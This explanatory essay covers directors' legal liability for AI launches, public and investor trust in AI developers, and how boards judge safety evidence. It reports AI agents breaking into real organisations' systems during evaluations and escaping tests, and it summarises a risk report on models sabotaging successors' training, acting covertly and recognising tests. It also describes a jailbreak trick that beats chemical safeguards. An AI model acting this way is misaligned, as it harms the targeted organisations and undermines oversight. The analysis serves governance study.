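Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022, Delaware has allowed a company's charter to protect some senior officers from damages for carelessness, but only in suits that shareholders bring on their own behalf. Oversight suits are brought on the company's behalf, so the charter can't protect officers in them. A chief executive who is grossly careless in launching a model could therefore owe the company damages even if the directors who supervised her owe nothing. This matters for AI developers because most of them leave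 the launch decision to executives.

The company's board normally decides whether to bring such a claim. Shareholders can bring it without the board's approval only by showing that at least half of its members could not judge the matter fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. On Larkfield's board of seven, that means four directors. The shareholders must also plead specific facts before they can question any witness. They can demand company records first, but since 2025 Delaware has ordinarily limited them to formal records, such as minutes and papers sent to the board. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts calling an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

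Boeing's second case shows how hard it is to hold directors liable. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing plane at about 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, citing dozens of warnings in the board's own papers. Zurn (2026), who had also decided the first case, dismissed this one in August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

After the crashes, Boeing's board discussed safety at every meeting, and a new safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders used 95 pages of their complaint to describe the reports that directors had received. Zurn thought that treating all of these reports as ignored warnings would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty. A warning counts only if it concerns the kind of wrongdoing that caused the loss and makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious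 disregard of duty.

Boeing's directors received a report that efforts to stop workers wrongly certifying production steps had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". This was not enough to sustain the oversight claim, because management was still working on the problem. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, note that the board had also agreed to slow production for safety. Directors can therefore fully meet their oversight duty even while the company's planes still have safety defects such as missing bolts.

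### SolarWinds and the limit at business risk

Both Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulations. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable when the company broke no law, because directors are supposed to take business risks, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out may think it was obviously foolish.

The leading example is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software made by SolarWinds, which exposed up to 18,000 customers. SolarWinds' share price fell by almost 40%. The company had used the password "solarwinds123". The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack came to light. One committee received a single briefing, and a follow-up planned for the next year never happened.

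Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but dismissed the case. SolarWinds had not broken the law. Guidance from the securities regulator and the stock exchange did not count, because neither body told the company how to protect its systems. The committees existed and had done some work, so their reporting was poor but not absent. Nobody had told the directors about the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. SC Media reported that Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in May 2023.

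Glasscock left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to monitor a business risk. No Delaware court had imposed such liability, though he could imagine it in an extreme case. He also doubted that a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to the board to make directors liable.

That doubt would help Larkfield's directors if a stranger misused the model. It would help OpenAI's directors less, because the company's own agents attacked Hugging Face. But shareholders suing OpenAI's directors would still have to show that the safety committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

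The executives who reportedly received emails from two employees warning about monitoring are in a weaker position, because shareholders could cite those emails. The executives could reply that no law required more monitoring and that the schedule was a business decision, an argument that might succeed under *Bingle*.

### Whether safety statutes turn AI risk into a matter of legal compliance

Directors have no discretion to break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. Suppose Larkfield would lose $20 million by waiting two weeks to launch, but launching now would break a statute with a maximum fine of $1 million. A director who knowingly votes to launch now is still disloyal to the company. If the violation also causes a large loss, the director can face a personal claim much larger than the fine.

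Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues on this basis that California's Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers follow their own published safety policies, has changed the position of AI boards. The essay concerns systems that improve themselves with little human control, and recommends that a company's lawyers present the safety of these systems to directors as a legal obligation. A board that never heard about the act would have a governance problem, but ignoring the act after hearing about it would raise a problem of bad faith. The essay concedes that no court has treated control of such systems as mission critical, and that failing to report to the state would not by itself prove bad faith.

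The argument applies to only some AI safety decisions. If directors know that a launch would violate the company's published policy, SB 53 makes the launch a breach of law rather than just a choice about risk. If the policy permits the launch, the act leaves directors free to judge whether the danger is acceptable, and that judgement resembles the business decisions that Delaware courts protect. The EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce severe risks, so knowingly breaching it could support a broader claim, though no Delaware court has decided this.

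The violation must also have caused the loss. If Larkfield sent the state a required summary three months late and a poisoner then used its model, shareholders would struggle to connect the two. They would have a better case if the policy required engineers to repair the weakness that the poisoner used and they had not done so.

This gives directors a personal reason to prefer a vague policy. OpenAI's binding framework omits the instruction to halt development that appears in its voluntary framework. Whatever the company's reason, the omission means shareholders have one fewer legal duty they can accuse its directors of ignoring.

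### Two sets of minutes at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's policy says that it will not release a model with a known weakness in its protection against chemical weapons unless it has repaired the weakness or blocked the affected answers. Seven of the nine failures came from one trick, and the repair will take two weeks. The board meets on 3 March, two days before the launch. The minutes might read in either of these ways:

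| | Defensible | Indefensible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in the past year | Safety committee met six times and reported to the board each time | No committee; no safety report to the board |
| Advice on 3 March | Counsel: launching with the weakness open would breach our policy and SB 53 | The same |
| Discussion | Directors ask how the nine failures were distributed and whether the trick has variants | Directors note the maximum fine of $1 million and the $20 million cost of waiting |
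| Decision | Launch with the affected chemistry answers blocked; report on the repair by 17 March | Launch as planned; next discussion of safety in the autumn |

Suppose a poisoner finds a variant that gets through in either case, and Larkfield pays the victims $2 billion. The directors with the defensible minutes would probably win. They had a reporting system, understood the warning, and chose a response they believed was lawful. They may have been wrong not to wait for the repair, but that would show poor judgement at most.

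The other directors are exposed to liability under both *Caremark* routes. They set up no system for learning about the company's central risk, and when a warning reached them anyway, they knowingly broke the law for profit.

Few lawyers would let a board approve minutes that candid. The minutes would more likely say only that "management presented an update on the launch". Such minutes protect directors less than they seem to, since directors may later need to prove that they asked questions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) makes the same point about the first Boeing case. Directors should record their oversight in documents that shareholders can obtain.

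The case against the second board would be considerably weaker if Larkfield's policy did not mention known weaknesses, because the launch might then break no law. Comparing $20 million with the risk of an attack would be a business judgement, even if a callous one. Shareholders could still complain that the board had no safety reporting at all, but they would have to persuade a court to go further than *Bingle* did.

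Boards also need to know whether the monitoring works. Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged but affects how directors prove good faith. If software filters which problems people see, a fall in the number of alerts may be as worrying as a rise. Directors who learn that a monitor is missing things and keep relying on it may be ignoring a warning, even if no alert identified a particular danger.

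### The Meta trial and the suits over training data

Meta's directors came closer than any others to a judgment. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers of letting Facebook break privacy rules. The company had paid the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), this was the first suit with *Caremark* claims to reach trial, almost 30 years after the original decision.

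The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reported that the shareholders had sought $8 billion. The $190 million settlement was about 2.4% of that. Meta's board also agreed to change its policies on insider trading and whistleblowers. The defendants had denied every allegation, and the court approved the settlement in April 2026 without ruling on the allegations.

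Shareholders have since brought similar suits over AI. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a shareholder sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors, after authors and others accused the company of copyright infringement. The *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that Apple's directors and officers knew the company was extracting voiceprints from recordings without the consent Illinois law requires.

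In November, a shareholder lawsuit accused the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of ignoring "blazing red" flags, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The suit alleges that Alphabet unlawfully trained models on creative works, images and voiceprints, and misled the public.

None of these three cases concerns a model that could help a poisoner or escape from a test. Their subjects make legal sense, because copyright and biometric privacy statutes give shareholders an alleged violation on which to base a claim. A win against Alphabet's directors would make boards more careful about where their data comes from, but it would not settle whether directors can be liable for a dangerous but lawful release.

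### What changes at a public benefit corporation

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same duty of oversight. They must also balance profit against other interests, but Delaware law makes that duty hard to enforce against them personally.

Directors satisfy their duties when they make a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict. If a director without a conflict gets the balance wrong, the law does not treat the mistake as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says otherwise, so the usual clause excusing carelessness protects her.

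These rules protect a director who votes to delay a model as well as one who votes to launch it. Shareholders of an ordinary company could accuse a director of sacrificing their money to benefit the public, but that accusation is harder to make at a public benefit corporation. Members of the public who would benefit from the corporation's stated purpose have no claim of their own, because directors owe them no duty. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

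OpenAI's rule that only its mission counts in safety decisions is stricter than this balancing duty, but the company's agreement with California's attorney general does not give an injured person a claim against its directors.

### What directors risk by signing a prospectus

Directors face a greater risk of personal liability for a careless statement in a prospectus than for a careless safety decision. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was materially false or misleading when it took effect. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue every director, including those who didn't sign the statement, and the senior officers who must sign it. Anthropic's directors will be exposed to these claims once the company's own registration statement takes effect.

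Larkfield might write in its prospectus that "our safeguards blocked 98% of attempts to obtain dangerous chemical information". This is true, but an investor would probably also want to know that one trick worked 17.5% of the time. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company may be liable even for an honest opinion if it omits facts that undercut the basis investors would expect the opinion to have. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could be such an opinion if the company's safety staff had said the opposite.

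Warning investors that something might happen does not protect a company from being sued if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for presenting security failures as a mere possibility after Google had found a flaw that exposed users' data. An AI developer runs the same risk if it warns that its agents "could" escape a test when they already have.

Under Section 11, the company has almost no defence to a false statement, but a director can use the due diligence defence by showing that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. In *BarChris*, a 1968 case, a director who had joined shortly before the offering relied on assurances from the company's officers. The court held him liable because he had not checked them.

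For the sentence about the safeguards, a Larkfield director could ask for the test results behind the 98%, speak to the testers without their managers, and keep a note of the answers. Her task is easier for any part that an outside expert prepared and agreed to let the company use, because she needs only to have had no reasonable ground to doubt it. But the expert then becomes liable for that part, which may discourage safety evaluators from agreeing.

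The sums can be large. Suppose Larkfield sells 50 million shares at $100 each, and they are worth $70 when investors sue over the hidden weakness, a total loss of $1.5 billion. If the defendants prove that a general fall in AI stocks caused $1 billion of that loss, the damages fall to $500 million. An outside director who did not know about the false statement normally pays in proportion to her fault. If she were 2% at fault, she would owe $10 million, and possibly some of what other defendants could not pay.

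### Who pays the bill

Directors seldom pay such sums themselves. A company can promise to cover their costs (an indemnity) and can also buy them insurance, which covers different things.

| Claim | Can the company pay the damages? | Does directors' insurance usually pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight suit on the company's behalf | No, only legal costs | Yes, unless a court finally finds deliberate wrongdoing |
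| Misleading prospectus | The securities regulator considers this against public policy | Yes, with the same exception |
| Victim's suit against an executive | Yes, if the executive acted in good faith | Often not, because many policies exclude bodily injury |

The company cannot pay directors' damages in an oversight suit because those damages are owed to the company itself. It can pay their legal fees during the case if the directors promise to repay the money if they are later found not to qualify for reimbursement. Directors who are found liable to the company can keep the money for those fees only if the court agrees.

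Insurance therefore pays for most settlements. Insurers paid the whole $190 million in the Meta case and the $237.5 million for Boeing's directors. If Larkfield's directors faced a $2 billion claim with $200 million of cover, both sides would have good reason to settle for $200 million or less. The directors could not pay the rest, and a trial might end in a finding of deliberate wrongdoing that would let the insurer refuse to pay anything.

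Directors rarely pay settlements with their own money. In a well-known exception in 2005, former directors of WorldCom, a telecommunications company that had collapsed after an accounting fraud, personally paid more than $20 million to settle claims by investors.

Insurance weakens the threat of personal liability, but an insured director still has to hand over documents, answer questions under oath and explain herself in public. Her cover may also be narrower than she thinks. W. R. Berkley wrote its broad AI exclusion for directors' policies as well as other kinds. At a company whose only product is AI, that exclusion could leave directors without cover for almost any claim about the business, so they would need to read their policy before voting on a launch.

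## Does a company's safety record decide who trusts it?

Insurers can pay a settlement for Larkfield's directors, but they can't make customers renew their contracts or persuade researchers to stay. If careless developers lost people's trust, executives would have a reason to be careful even if they were insured. This works only if people find out how a company behaves, care about it, and can withdraw something the company needs, such as their business or their labor.

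| Who | What they can observe | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Accounts, the prospectus, outside ratings | Money for the next share sale |
| Business customers | How well the model does their own work | Contracts, at the cost of switching |
| Employees | Internal tests, arguments and near misses | Their work, and their silence |
| The public | News reports and the chatbots they use | Their custom and their votes |

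People trust a company if they keep relying on it, and the company deserves that trust if it would make sound safety decisions even when nobody outside could see them. Larkfield's customers trusted it on the morning of its launch, even though one trick still defeated its safeguards 17.5% of the time.

### What the safety ratings measure

Outsiders judging whether a company deserves trust can start with its safety policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

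Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. The criteria covered who owns each risk, who can challenge management, how auditors and the board take part, and whether staff can speak up. Eight companies scored zero on the criterion for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A policy that combined the best governance provisions already in use would score 75%, so companies could improve by adopting each other's provisions.

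Scoring a company's published policy can't show whether the company follows it. xAI promised in its policy to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without the document in which developers usually report them. Other companies might do more than they write down. The researchers also gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee, whose four members are all company officers. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy. Anthropic's 49% is for the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite.

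More recent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which include conduct such as responses to incidents. Five of the companies appear in both evaluations:

| Company | SaferAI governance score, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute governance grade, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute overall grade |
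|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | F | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C |

xAI did better than Google DeepMind on written governance but much worse on the institute's evidence. The two evaluations define governance differently, since the institute looked mainly at each company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Both results can be right, but an investor who read only one of them would rank the two companies in the opposite order from an investor who read only the other.

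The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-ins. It also has its own views, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

A high grade does not mean a company has kept its promises. The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest overall grades, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Companies with lower grades may have had fewer pledges to weaken.

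### What investors learn from a warning of catastrophe

Anthropic's prospectus devotes an unusual amount of space to risks, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages according to Nolan. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It also says that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

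Caution may also cost a company money. The Pentagon dispute could, according to one warning, harm Anthropic's reputation however the courts rule. An investor who cares only about returns might therefore see a firm safety position as a financial risk.

How much an investor should trust a developer that admits a safety failure depends on how likely careful and careless developers are to make such an admission. Suppose 20% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones have a serious test failure each year, and that careful developers disclose these failures 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. Then 18% of each group discloses a failure, so a disclosure doesn't help an investor tell which kind of developer she is dealing with. The careful developers' higher disclosure rate exactly offsets their lower failure rate.

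If the law required every developer to disclose failures, 20% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones would report one. A company that reported a failure would then have a 75% chance of being careless. Investors would learn more, though no company would earn credit for honesty.

Securities law requires a prospectus to cover material risks, so Anthropic deserves only limited credit for its warnings. Investors learn little from the general warning about catastrophe, because any frontier developer could print it. The admission about measuring alignment is more useful because it identifies a specific weakness in the company's evidence.

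A warning of catastrophe may even attract some investors. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that sceptics see AI companies' talk of danger as partly an attempt to make their products seem all-powerful. The same warning could make a reader less confident that Anthropic is safe but more confident that it will make money.

There is little sign that fear of catastrophe has cut off the industry's funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argue that the industry's investors are betting on speed. But those agreements came before Anthropic's prospectus, so they cannot show how investors reacted to it. Daily share prices cannot show this either, because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded when it filed.

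### What business customers notice

Vesterby, the invented bank that checks payments with Larkfield's model, would soon notice if the model began to miss fraud. It would have no reason to notice that the model could help a poisoner, and it would lose nothing if the model did so, unless the model then became unavailable. So Vesterby can be right to trust the product even if Larkfield makes poor safety decisions.

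A purchasing manager who looked up Larkfield's safety grade would learn little about the product. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

Switching developers over safety may also achieve little. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins about a week apart, so a customer that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in July would have found a similar problem there.

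Workplace use of AI was growing quickly before the attack on Hugging Face. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI daily for work rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November 2025, while the share who never used it for work fell from 58% to 45%. These figures come from a survey of individuals, not from company purchases, and they end months before the attack.

It is unknown whether the attack drove business customers away from OpenAI, because the necessary data does not appear to be public. A researcher would need to compare OpenAI's contract renewals before and after July 2026 with those of a similar developer that had no incident. Total revenue would not be enough, because it could keep growing with the market while some customers left over safety.

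### Why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Employees have much better information. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Fortune reported that his posts about leaving reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, but his argument was narrower than that. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone,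 and he left the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

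The 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. Hubinger's statement about the plan is stronger evidence, because he works on the problem and would normally have reason to describe the company's progress favourably. It also gives reason to doubt that Anthropic could safely build superintelligence now, however well the company follows its policy.

Yet Hubinger stayed. He and Coxon seem to have agreed on the danger and disagreed about whether working at Anthropic was still justified. An employee with a low opinion of his company's safety prospects may therefore still stay, particularly if he thinks his replacement would be less careful.

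Coxon's resignation and the earlier resignations over safety at both companies are anecdotes, so they do not show whether people leave careless developers more often than careful ones. Testing that would require resignation rates and honest accounts of why people left.

The resignation may still have had an effect. Four days later, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, though he could have been planning the promise for weeks. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring.

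Resignations can also make a company look more trusted. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 safety researchers say in a staff survey that they trust its leaders. Ten of the other 30 resign, and the company replaces them with people who trust the leaders. The next survey shows 80% trust, although the leaders have changed nothing and the company has lost ten people who might have objected to a launch.

Letting worried employees speak in public also has drawbacks. A spoof prospectus in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) lists the risks that staff will frighten everyone on social media and that they will leave if the company stops them. Companies do face this choice. If Anthropic had silenced Hubinger, investors might have felt calmer, but they would have been less informed.

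### Public distrust and rising use

Many people know too little about individual developers to reward the careful ones. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. In May, most respondents to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) did not know enough about AI companies to tell them apart.

The penalty for carelessness is weaker when a company's rivals share the loss of customers. Suppose Larkfield and its four rivals each have a fifth of the market, and an accident with Larkfield's model makes 100,000 people give up AI. If those people can't tell the companies apart, Larkfield loses about 20,000 of them and its rivals lose the other 80,000.

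Some people do distinguish between companies. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th in its poll of the reputations of 100 highly visible brands, about three months after the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute had therefore not ruined the company's reputation, but the ranking does not show whether people admired its safety decisions or just liked its products.

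Politics affects these judgements too. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Both groups were judging the same safety record, so the record alone can't explain why the gap widened.

People also keep using products from an industry they say they distrust. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks. Trust in the industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while reported use kept rising. NORC found that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%.

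The distrust may still be sincere. Laughlin found that most consumers trust themselves to use AI, so they may think they can catch its mistakes. Others may find it too useful to give up. A developer that watched only its usage figures would see no penalty for being distrusted.

The most recent of these polls followed the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 American adults thought so in late September, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of all adults polled thought AI was developing too slowly. But one poll cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, and these questions were about AI as a whole rather than particular companies.

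Much public worry about AI has little to do with decisions to train or release a dangerous model, so a developer could make every safety decision well and still face it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025 and found that the two most common fears were that AI would cost people their jobs (64%) and that people would depend on AI to think (56%).

The public may have more influence through politics than through purchases. About eight in ten adults in Labow's poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Voters who can't tell developers apart can still support a law that applies to all of them, though 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

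### When looking for failures makes a company look worse

A company can also lose trust by searching for its own safety failures and announcing them, although this should earn trust. A developer that never searches has nothing to announce. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

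Suppose Larkfield reviews 100,000 transcripts and finds five break-ins, while a rival reviews 1,000 and finds none. If the rival's models misbehaved just as often, it would still have about a 95% chance of finding none. A newspaper that counted incidents would rank the rival first, even though its clean record is almost no evidence that its models behave better.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that calls its system safe should also state what would show that the system is unsafe. For example, Larkfield could announce before its launch that it will block all chemistry answers if anyone finds a trick that works more than 5% of the time. Customers could then report such a trick and see whether Larkfield blocked the answers.

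## What evidence would justify a board's confidence?

Directors have to judge a developer before customers do. They rely on a claim about a model's danger that other people made and tested, and that no outsider has had a chance to disprove. Their confidence is defensible if they can produce a stated claim about the residual risk, evidence that could have shown the claim to be false, an independent challenge to it, and a record made before the decision.

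A safety claim has to specify the model, the use, the harm and the period it covers. "Our safeguards are strong" is too vague for any test result to contradict.

The right kind of evidence can help explain why a safety failure happened. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed its models' break-ins at real companies mainly to a faulty test setup. According to this account, the models attacked the companies because they believed they were in a simulation.

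Researchers then tested that explanation. They reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the targets were real. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed they weren't, it should have stopped. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic revised its explanation, attributing the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

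An independent challenger needs to be free to object, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. The record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who made the decision, and whether they accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. It should also show whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. A record written afterwards proves only that someone dissented, not that the dissent could have changed anything.

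### How a safety case connects a claim to its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones that can be checked. For example, Larkfield, the invented company, might claim that for three months after launch, known tricks for getting help with a toxic chemical will rarely work and new ones will not work for long.

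| What must be true | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No known trick works more than 5% of the time | Repeated attempts with each trick | One trick that does |
| The safeguards run on every customer's conversations | Random samples of live traffic | A conversation that bypassed them |
| Staff can block all chemistry answers within an hour of hearing about a new trick | Unannounced drills | A drill that takes longer |

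The main claim depends on all three rows of the table. If directors are 95% sure of each row, and a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, they should be only about 86% sure of all three together. The table also helps directors decide what to ask. For example, a director who knows nothing about chemistry can still ask when someone last sampled the traffic.

Anthropic made this kind of argument before its policy required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had shared unredacted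 drafts with it.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers its models as of 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) identifies the changes since February. The company raised its estimates for two of the four dangers it rates, though neither went above "low". The estimate for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The estimate for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had become too easy to distinguish between successive models.

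The danger in the misalignment section is sabotage. A model that staff use throughout an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment the company knows about is low.
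3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. The company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive, unnoticed kind.
7. The company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.
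8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

The sixth claim is noticeably weaker than the rest. Anthropic would not be confident of stopping a thoroughly misaligned model if nobody knew it was misaligned, so its argument depends heavily on the first and third claims. The company lists reasons to doubt those too: its models may be better at covert action and recognise tests more often than it thinks, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

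The report also includes Claude's review of the argument. Claude may find mistakes that people overlooked, but a board could hardly count the review as independent.

### METR's agreement and its doubts

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that Amodei had promised outside evaluators in September. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

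Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

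Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. For a director, this doubt matters more than the agreement. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a company's methods produce a reassuring report for 90% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. A reassuring report then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%. If the methods produced reassuring reports for only 10% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. A board therefore needs to ask how often the company's methods would miss a dangerous model. One way to find out is to test them on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

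In May, METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict on the February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was low but found Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion inadequate.

Limited capabilities are a good reason for confidence as long as the models' capabilities stay limited. A board that relies on this reason has to know how quickly the models are improving, which was the subject of METR's next dispute with Anthropic.

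### A speed-up of just under two

Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

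The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If models normally became nine times more powerful in a year, by the policy's measure of computing power combined with better algorithms, they would have to become 81 times more powerful in a year to reach it. AI doing the research must also plausibly account for much of the acceleration.

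In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had better access for this work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that progress on a benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

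Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The estimated acceleration also falls from double to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and the estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an exact doubling.

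On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The wording let Anthropic say it had met the threshold without conceding that its models had reached it in July.

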